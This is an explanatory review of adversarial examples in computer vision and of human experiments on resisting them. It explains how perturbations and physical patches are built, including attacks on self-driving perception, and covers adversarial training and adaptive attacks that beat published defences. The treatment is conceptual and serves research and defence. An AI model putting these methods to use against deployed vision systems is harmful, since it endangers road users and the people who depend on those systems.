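# How people recognise objects in adversarial images, and whether machine vision can borrow the method

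## What are adversarial examples, and what is claimed about people's resistance to them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In computer vision the input is usually a photograph, and the change, called the perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Buckner (2020), describes some of the standard cases. One network labelled a minutely altered panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Another classified a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a yield sign, and a face-recognition system identified a 40-year-old man in patterned glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People looking at the same pictures see a panda, a stop sign with stickers and a man in odd glasses.

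Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates those against the simple classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks, and defences have lagged behind attacks ever since.

People's apparent immunity has interested engineers as well as psychologists. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for self-driving cars and justifies it with the theory that people cope so well because they know which attributes belong to which kind of object and notice how the objects in a scene relate to one another. Testing that theory requires knowing what an attacker does to an image.

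### From pixels to a label, and back

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common input size, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces one score for each possible label. The scores are then converted into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

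Training sets the weights. For each training image, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how quickly. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

An attacker runs the same machinery the other way: the weights stay fixed, the pixels change, and the loss goes up. Write f for the network, x for the original image, y for its true label, d for the perturbation and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the d that solves

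maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the perturbation, ‖d‖ₚ, and the subscript p determines how that size is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. With p = 2, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change. Under this formula, any wrong answer counts as a success. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, lowers the loss for that label instead.

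Researchers usually carry out the search with projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The method starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has exceeded the budget, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times for each of five images and found that the final loss was about the same every time. This suggests, but does not prove, that the method gets close to the worst perturbation the budget allows.

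A linear classifier, which has a single layer of weights, gives the simplest illustration of why such small changes are enough. The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), but the numbers here are invented. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs in grey images of 100 × 100 pixels. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and that a photograph of a cat scores +12. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 2 steps out of 255 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 2 steps. Each change lowers the score by only 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, but because all 10,000 changes lower it, the score falls by 20, from +12 to −8. If the classifier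 turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, it goes from more than 99.99% confidence in "cat" to more than 99.9% confidence in "dog".

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.2. In general, coordinated changes shift it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read.

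Goodfellow and colleagues went on to argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around any given image, but this is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which the change from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces of the network's function, which contradicts the assumption. The arithmetic shows why a large number of inputs helps an attacker, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

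### Digital perturbations, physical attacks and fooling images

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixel values before they reach the network. The search above also assumes a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers, but NIST reports that recent methods succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model, because it will often work on the target too.

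A physical attack changes something in the world that a camera then captures. Most often the attacker uses a patch, a printed pattern on part of an object. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explains that a patch covers a limited area, but the attacker faces little or no restriction on colour within it. Yu and colleagues also consider patches on screens that an attacker mounts on a vehicle, and patterns projected onto an object from a distance. All of these have to work despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance, and despite the flaws of printers and camera sensors. *AdvScene* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the field. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss for one image. Even so, existing methods often have limited success rates in difficult real conditions, according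 to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026).

Fooling images are made without starting from a picture of an object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced them with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps a mutated image if the network gives it a higher probability for some label than it gave any earlier image. Some of the results looked like television static, others like regular abstract patterns. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled the patterns with a median confidence of 88%, about the same as for natural photographs. The "starfish" pattern had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, but neither had the overall structure of the object.

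Resisting a perturbed photograph means still naming the right object, whereas resisting a fooling image, which has no right object, means not seeing one in it. We can therefore learn little from an experiment on fooling images about how people handle a doctored stop sign.

### Why the definition rests on the mistake

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, following an older wording of Goodfellow's. This includes a bright patch on a road sign, even though anyone can see it. They reject the narrower definition of an image that looks unchanged to people but fools a machine. They wanted to test whether images optimised against networks could also mislead people, and the narrower definition rules that out in advance. Human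 judgement would be correct by definition if "adversarial" meant "at odds with human judgement", and an image that changed what a person saw would not count if it meant "imperceptible".

Judging whether someone has misclassified a perturbed photograph requires a correct label, which is hard to determine because the photograph no longer records a real scene. As a working rule, Elsayed and colleagues use the label people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. In their main condition they used a budget of 32 steps out of 255. Such a perturbation is visible on a screen, but a person with unlimited time still sees the original animal or vegetable.

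Under this definition, "people resist adversarial examples" is an empirical claim that could be false, or true only for some budgets and viewing times.

### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. For each training image the algorithm first searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training data:

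minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + d, y), with d inside the budget ].

Adversarial training has made networks more resistant to attack, but only partly. In 2017 their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on clean images. Adversarial training also tends to protect mainly against the type of perturbation used in training, which Yu and colleagues give as one reason to look for other methods.

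In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and accounts for it when searching for a perturbation. If the defence cleans up an image before classifying it, the attacker optimises through the cleaning step. If a detector checks the network's internal activity for anything unusual, the attacker looks for a perturbation that reproduces the internal activity of a normal image from another class. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. No single attack worked against all thirteen, so no routine test can settle whether a new defence works. A high score against attackers who do not know about a defence is weak evidence that it works.

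### The claim about people

Yu and colleagues start by observing that people are "much more resilient against adversarial examples" than networks and can find the true label quickly. They write that recent cognitive psychology lets us attribute this to "humans' ability to associate object-specific attributes and recognize inter-object relations". They cite three studies for these two claims: an experiment on whether people can decipher adversarial images, an eye-tracking study, and a modelling study of how people recognise objects in moving scenes. On the road, the attributes include fixed ones, such as shape and texture, and behaviour, such as vehicles slowing down at a stop sign.

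The passage contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People are resilient to adversarial examples. Only measurements of people's accuracy on such images can show this, for a stated kind of attack, budget and viewing time.
2. People use attributes and relations to recognise objects. Experiments with ordinary images can settle this, for instance by removing an object's colour or putting it in the wrong surroundings and seeing whether recognition suffers.
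3. That use is what makes people resilient. Here the experimenter has to interfere with attributes or relations in adversarial images and find that people's resilience drops.
4. Machines with the same ability would be resilient too. This calls for building such a machine and letting adaptive attackers loose on it.

The causal claim does not follow from people being both resilient and good at using attributes, because their resilience could have other causes. Elsayed and colleagues list differences between human vision and networks that could explain it. Human vision is sharp only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, so a fine perturbation towards the edge of view may never register. That could protect even a person who did not know what a stop sign is for. The visual cortex also has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas the networks they studied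 pass information forward only.

A machine's robustness does not show that it recognises things as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is chance, on the images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The images were a deliberately hard test, but the results show that a network can gain robustness and still categorise images differently from people.

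Yu and colleagues also make an engineering argument that could hold for cars even if the account of people is wrong. They reason that an attacker would have to make extensive changes in three-dimensional space over time to forge an object's shape or behaviour, and that these changes would reveal the attack. But a car that relies on cameras has to estimate an object's size, texture and motion from the same images the attacker has tampered with, so an adaptive attacker can target those estimates without forging the object itself.

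## How well do people withstand adversarial images?

Experiments can directly measure people's resilience to adversarial images only by counting how often they name the right object when the true label is among the options. Several of the best-known experiments used other tasks. Some asked people to choose between two labels that were both wrong, or to say which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat. Others asked people to guess what a machine had answered. We can still learn something about human vision from these tasks.

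In all these experiments, researchers cannot compute a brain's gradient as an attacker can compute a network's, so they build the perturbation using networks and test whether it also affects people. If it does not, people may be robust, or the networks may have been poor substitutes for them.

### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues optimised each perturbation against ten substitute networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. In front of each network they placed a layer that blurs the picture more towards the edges, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a screen and saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to cut short any further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and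 dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small effect of the attack shows up in their accuracy. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time for recurrent processing.

In the main condition, the photograph carried a perturbation of 32 steps out of 255 that pushed the networks towards the wrong answer. Noise alone could reduce accuracy, so the control images carried the same perturbation upside down. Flipping it keeps its size and pixel values, but it no longer lines up with the content of the photograph. When the images were tested on two networks that had not been used to build them, the flipped perturbations changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

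People made more errors on the attacked images than on the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again as the first in a longer series. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rates, and a Cohen's d of 0.66, meaning that the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy was lower on the attacked images in 61 of the 91 pairings of a participant with a task, as most participants did more than one of the three tasks.

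Elsayed and colleagues also ran a condition in which neither answer was correct, with a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40. For example, participants had to choose between cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". If the perturbation only added noise, they would have picked dog half the time. In all three tasks, people picked the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbation was pushing them towards a particular answer. This effect was reliable when people answered quickly, but not in their slowest third of responses.

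Elsayed and colleagues had only informal evidence that people still see the right object when they can look for as long as they like. They invited readers to look for themselves, and they asked 13 people by email about a spider that hurried participants had often taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on the attacked images and 8.9% on the flipped ones. That is a gap of about 4.6 points, though they point out that a perturbation this large may hide parts of the picture that people need. People still chose correctly more than 86% of the time on images of a kind that usually fooled unfamiliar networks.

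### Bias without misidentification

A budget of 32 is large for machine-learning research, where 8 is more common. To find out whether smaller perturbations affect people at all, Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to compare images rather than name them. In three online experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and picked the one that looked more like a given class. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255.

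The simplest version of the experiment used photographs of the class being tested. For a photograph of a cat, one perturbation made networks more confident of "cat" and the other made them less confident. People tended to choose the picture that networks more confidently labelled "cat", but a perturbation that sharpened or blurred the cat could have had the same effect. The next experiment therefore used photographs of other things. One version of each photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping the perturbation keeps its statistics the same, but one of the two can still be easier to see on the photograph.

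The last of the three deals with that objection. Both versions carried an attack, for example one towards "cat" and one towards "truck", and participants judged which of the pair looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the cleaner picture would pick the same one each time, but people's choices changed with the question. The drawback is that the question is odd, since a participant might have to decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

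In all three experiments, people chose the attacker's picture more often than chance. Averaged over the four perturbation budgets, they did so 53% to 55% of the time in the experiment with real members of the class and 55% to 57% of the time in the other two (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with the budget and was statistically reliable even at 2 steps out of 255. At that budget, people chose the attacker's picture 52% of the time in the cat-or-truck type of task, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to build the attack.

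To compare the two figures, suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a fraction q of the pairs and that the viewer guesses on the rest. The viewer then chooses the attacker's picture with probability q + (1 − q)/2. For people, 52% gives q = 0.04, so the perturbation decides one pair in 25. For the network, 85.3% gives q ≈ 0.71. Real answers do not divide so neatly into guessing and knowing, and some people were surely not paying attention, which pulls the human figure towards 50%. But inattention would have to be extreme to explain such a large gap.

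The 52% measures a bias in a forced choice, not how often people misidentified images. When people had to pick the more cat-like of two omelettes, the perturbation swayed their choice slightly, but nobody in these experiments mistook an omelette for a cat. A misidentification occurs when someone who could have given the true label gives another one. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested for this by asking people to classify perturbed images shown one at a time. People made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16.

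Noticing a perturbation is different from being misled by it. A person can notice it and still name the object, or miss it and lean very slightly towards the attacker's class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 images contained a perturbation, at budgets up to 8.

The bias is real, so adversarial perturbations are not meaningless noise to human vision. When Veerabadran and colleagues had 396 people compare attacks from two families of network, they reliably preferred those whose perturbations contained more edges. People seem to pick up some of the same fine statistical structure as the networks do. But a small bias in forced choices is no evidence against the kind of resilience that matters on a road, where a driver must still see a stop sign.

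### Perturbations that people do fall for

The experiments so far mostly showed people adversarial images made with networks that are easy to fool. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks instead and got a very different result.

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each test image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern before or after it. The participant then chose from nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) without a time limit. The true category was always among the options, so this was a restricted naming task. Before the analysis, they corrected for random clicking, which they estimated from trials with a plain blue circle or triangle.

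The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different strengths. Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. When the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at the largest perturbation budget in the main comparison. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice among nine categories.

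That largest budget was 30, in the p = 2 measure with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, would change each value by 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or roughly 20 steps out of 255. That is visible, and well above the budget of 8 steps common in robustness tests. But a budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can still recognise objects under random noise of the same size. With the most effective network, people began choosing the target category more than 10% of the time at a much smaller budget of about 9, or about 6 steps per value.

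The attack worked on photographs from two different sources. It led people to choose the target category 55% of the time with pictures collected from the internet and social media, and 51% of the time with pictures of the same nine categories from another source. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had no effect, so the network's changes were more effective than a faint overlay of the target.

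The disruption stayed about the same for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that people's resilience isn't due entirely to extra processing time. However, nobody in this experiment had unlimited viewing time or could study the picture while answering.

Gaziv and colleagues also made an unusually fair comparison between people and machines. They tested the perturbations on a second adversarially trained network, of the same type as the first but trained from a different random start, because a network attacked through its own gradient is bound to do worse than a person attacked through a substitute network. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this second network. People's advantage over an ordinary network is far bigger.

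A plausible reason that adversarial training produces attacks that work on people is that the trained network no longer responds to small meaningless changes, so the search for an attack has to find changes that resemble parts of the target object. A result in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) fits this explanation. The method alters a picture as much as possible while keeping part of a network's response to it unchanged. People recognised the altered pictures better when the method used an adversarially trained network than when it used an ordinary one.

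The evidence doesn't justify treating these networks as models of human vision. Reznik and colleagues also tested their four robust classifiers on images designed to make other pairs of models disagree. The classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance but worse than the majority vote of other people did, and 17 further robust models showed the same pattern. Adversarially trained networks share some of our weaknesses and can be used to find them, but they categorise many other images differently from people.

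### Did the person fail, or did the picture change?

Suppose a perturbation alters a photograph of a dog so that 60% of viewers call it a cat. Under the working rule of Elsayed and colleagues, the clean photograph's label stays correct, so those viewers are wrong. But if the picture now contains a recognisable cat, it seems odd to call them mistaken.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255. This was a record at the time. Their projections suggested that larger models and more data would never raise accuracy much beyond 90%, and they wanted to know whether the remaining images could be classified at all.

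The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when they were attacked. Three members of the research team assigned each of these attacked images to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also classified these images. The three people then classified the clean versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and at least 21% lower for each person.

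The study's headline figure of 90.46% for human accuracy partly rests on the assumption that people would have named the other 7,371 images correctly because the network did. The figure implies that the three raters got about 64% of the 2,629 hard images right, compared with 44.12% for GPT-4. If people would have misnamed a few of the images they never saw, their true accuracy is lower. The attack was also aimed at the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that these results don't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at people.

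They then sorted the 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one named it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. Many of these were ambiguous, with no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters agreed on the same wrong class, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe these as clear depictions of that other class. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

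People's answers decided which images were valid, so the images that remain are largely those on which people do well. The rise in the human estimate therefore cannot show that people are robust. The procedure can still show that a benchmark penalises a network for answers that people would also give, which was the aim of Bartoldson and colleagues. The 7% is a rough estimate in any case, because there were only three raters, they knew what the study was for, and the images were just 32 pixels across.

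*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration that supports the same conclusion. During a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, the audience saw two images that had fooled a robust model and chose a label for each from a short list of classes. They overwhelmingly called a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain, which were the classes the attack had targeted. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two images and one lecture audience.

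How well people recognise an altered image depends on more than the size of the change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes. They saw 25 photographs at each level of difficulty and stayed above 93% correct at every level, while the accuracy of most of the models fell sharply, often from the easiest level on. A network adversarially fine-tuned on such images did much better. The masks are far more conspicuous than the changes that misled Bartoldson and colleagues' raters, but they do not imitate another object. People seem to cope better with large changes they can see as laid over the picture than with small ones that redraw the picture itself. Six participants are too few to settle that, and the images in the two studies differ greatly in resolution.

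### Fooling images and the guessing task

With fooling images, resilience means not seeing the object that the network reports. Zhou and Firestone (2018) reported the most cited human experiments on these images in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. What the participants deciphered was mostly the machine's answer. Yu and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper in support of their account of human resilience, and its title does suggest that people can see through an attack.

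Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to work out which label it had given. Seven of their eight experiments used this task or a very similar one; six of these recruited 200 people each and one recruited 400. In the eighth, they simply asked, "What is this?" Five of the eight experiments used fooling images. The other three used perturbed pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an adversarial texture.

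In those three, the true label was not among the options. With the digits, participants might see a distorted 4 and have to pick which other digit the machine had mistaken it for. The task presupposes that they can still tell what the digit is, and does not test whether they can.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported what share of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, and nearly everyone did. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed.

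| Images | Choice | People above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Mean agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
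| Television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits | Nine digits, without the true one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The experiments with 48 labels show how the two measures differ. Each participant saw 48 images, so random guessing would yield one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, and so did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if everyone guessed at random, about 37% would get exactly one match and about 26% would get two or more, so roughly 45% would count as agreeing. In the two experiments, 88% and 90% of participants did, so they were not guessing at random. But the average participant matched the machine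 on fewer than five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on a majority.

People's agreement with the machine varied from image to image. One pattern looked so much like a chain-link fence that almost anybody would call it one, but for 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also ranked the labels by how many people had chosen them, and the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average.

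Researchers suspected that people were narrowing down the options by colour and simple shape, so they tested 200 new participants on ten of the images. One image contained a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano with more than 99% confidence. For this image, half of the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange curve. Across the ten images, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when they were competing ones like these. Chance was 25%. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels, including the competing ones.

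In further experiments, agreement between people and the network depended on which images were used. One experiment used different patterns for the same ten categories, chosen because earlier participants had found them least like the category. Agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident. Static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated produced no agreement above chance on any single image. They also collected 20 patterns on which ten networks largely agreed. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person choosing among competing labels did so only about 10% of the time.

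Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. To try to rule out superficial matching, they asked people to choose between the machine's first and second choices. A round golden blob fits both "bagel" and "pretzel", for example, yet people still tended to choose the machine's first label. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99% confidence in its first choice has at most 1% left for the second, so the second label need not seem plausible to a person.

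Zhou and Firestone's other arguments are stronger. They accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the patterns spontaneously, but argue that a network does not do so either, because it can only pick the best label from a fixed list. People distinguish between looking like a dog, as a cloud may, and looking to be a dog, but a classifier cannot express the difference. On this view, fooling images seem strange partly because of the way networks have to answer. Zhou and Firestone also argue that people may fail to see a gibbon in the perturbed panda because the eye cannot register so faint a change, and not because of how they recognise objects.

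Dujmović and colleagues doubt that sharpness of vision is the main explanation, because the same algorithm produced some patterns that people could match to a label and others that they could not. They also mention attacks that only change an object's colour or pose. People see these changes clearly but disregard them.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. For many fooling images, people can tell a plausible label from an implausible one, but they rarely pick out the label the network assigns with high confidence. Zhou and Firestone go further and conjecture that any visible attack that transfers between good networks will tend to produce images that people find similar to the target class. The results for patterns that fooled ten networks support this when the alternative labels are random but count against it when the alternatives are close, so the evidence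 supports only a weak form of the conjecture.

The low agreement is evidence that people are resilient to adversarial images, since they do not see a volcano where the network does. These experiments cannot show how resilient people are, because participants who had to choose a label could not say that they saw no object.

### Budget, viewing time and task

The claim that people are resilient to adversarial examples therefore needs several qualifications before anyone can test it. It has the best support for perturbations of up to 16 steps out of 255, made using ordinary networks, when people view the images one at a time with no time limit and the true label is among the options. Under these conditions, people nearly always name the right object. At 32 steps, hurried viewers make more mistakes and unhurried ones still make a few. When the perturbations come from adversarially trained networks,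 the claim fails within the range of perturbation sizes that Gaziv and colleagues tested, unless one counts the altered picture as now showing a different object.

The list of options also affects the results. The naming tasks described here offered two, nine or ten categories. A short list can hide an error, because somebody who mistakes a perturbed dog for a fox will still choose "dog" if the only other option is "cat". It can also create an error by making viewers label a picture they would have called unrecognisable.

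Even the well-supported version of the claim concerns attacks designed for machines. Elsayed and colleagues recognised that, given their results, people with time to look may be fundamentally more robust than networks, or may be just as vulnerable to perturbations that nobody yet knows how to find. Gaziv and colleagues give some support to the second possibility, since they used a better model of human vision and found damaging perturbations that worse models had missed. They describe their figures as lower bounds on human sensitivity because a still better model might reveal smaller perturbations that work.

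For road safety, the relevant case is a driver in a moving car looking at a solid object with a visible patch or projection on it. None of these experiments measured how well people name the object under those conditions. The closest are the experiment with geometric masks, which had six participants, and Zhou and Firestone's experiments with patches and textured objects, which asked participants how the machine had classified the image. Drivers can very likely recognise a stop sign under a few stickers, but the support for this comes more from everyday experience than from the laboratory.

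## Which attributes do people use to identify an object?

Yu and colleagues rely on a theory that requires people to recognise things by their attributes, not just to know what those attributes are. Most adults can say that a stop sign is red, has eight sides, is made of metal and makes cars slow down. If some of these attributes come to mind only after they have recognised the sign, those attributes cannot have helped them recognise it, though they may help them notice a mistake.

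### Shape

People favour shape from early childhood, at least when they learn words. In 1988 the psychologists Landau, Smith and Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object and told them its name. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, all three groups later extended the name mostly to objects of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. *Objects’ Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) describes a later experiment by Landau's team. Children were more willing to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, even though either of those could have combed hair.

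These experiments test what children think a word covers, not how adults recognise a familiar object in a photograph. Many English names for household objects group them by shape, so learning those names may train children to attend to shape.

The best-known test with adults examined whether they identify objects by shape or by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images with an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Four convolutional networks (CNNs, which apply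 the same small filters across the whole picture) chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50, which classified the cat as an elephant, chose the shape 22.1% of the time.

The human figure probably exaggerates people's preference for shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. Many of the textures were also hard to identify, and someone who cannot tell that a pattern came from a clock will not answer "clock", even if they prefer to go by texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 88 people tried to name either the shape or the texture in such images. They agreed with one another at 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

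Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one attribute at a time. Twenty people saw photographs from 16 everyday categories for 200 milliseconds each. The researchers cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt an object's overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to break up smaller parts as well. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale. People kept 96.5% of their normal accuracy with the large tiles, 97.9% without fine texture and 99.9% without colour, but only 76.3% with the small tiles.

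People were still correct about 74% of the time (0.763 × 0.969, their accuracy on intact photographs), while random guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%. So people can often identify an object from small fragments that keep their texture and colour. However, the photographs were easy, since a network had classified most of them with high confidence. A tile from a 3 × 3 grid can also hold a dog's whole head. The results show that people rarely need the complete outline, but not that they can do without shape.

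### Colour

Colour helps most when it distinguishes an object from the things people might confuse it with, which Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, call colour diagnosticity. They gave 30 students ten seconds per object to list three perceptual features, and afterwards asked for each object's typical colour. Everyone said that bananas are typically yellow and sports cars typically red, but 83% had listed the colour first for the banana and only 23% for the sports car. For "chair", 90% said brown, but nobody had listed it first. The stop sign was among the objects with the most diagnostic colours. Everyone said it was red, and 80% had listed that first.

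Tanaka and Presnell then tested whether colour affects recognition. Another 45 students saw two names on a screen, such as "radish" and "onion", followed by a picture in colour or greyscale, and pressed a key to show which name fitted. Colour made them faster for objects with a diagnostic colour, such as bananas, but not for objects without one, such as lamps. Naming and verification experiments gave the same result, and in those experiments people also identified objects with a diagnostic colour faster in their usual colours than in wrong ones. When the researchers degraded an object's shape but kept its colour, recognition suffered less for objects with a diagnostic colour, which suggests that colour can partly make up for a poor view of shape.

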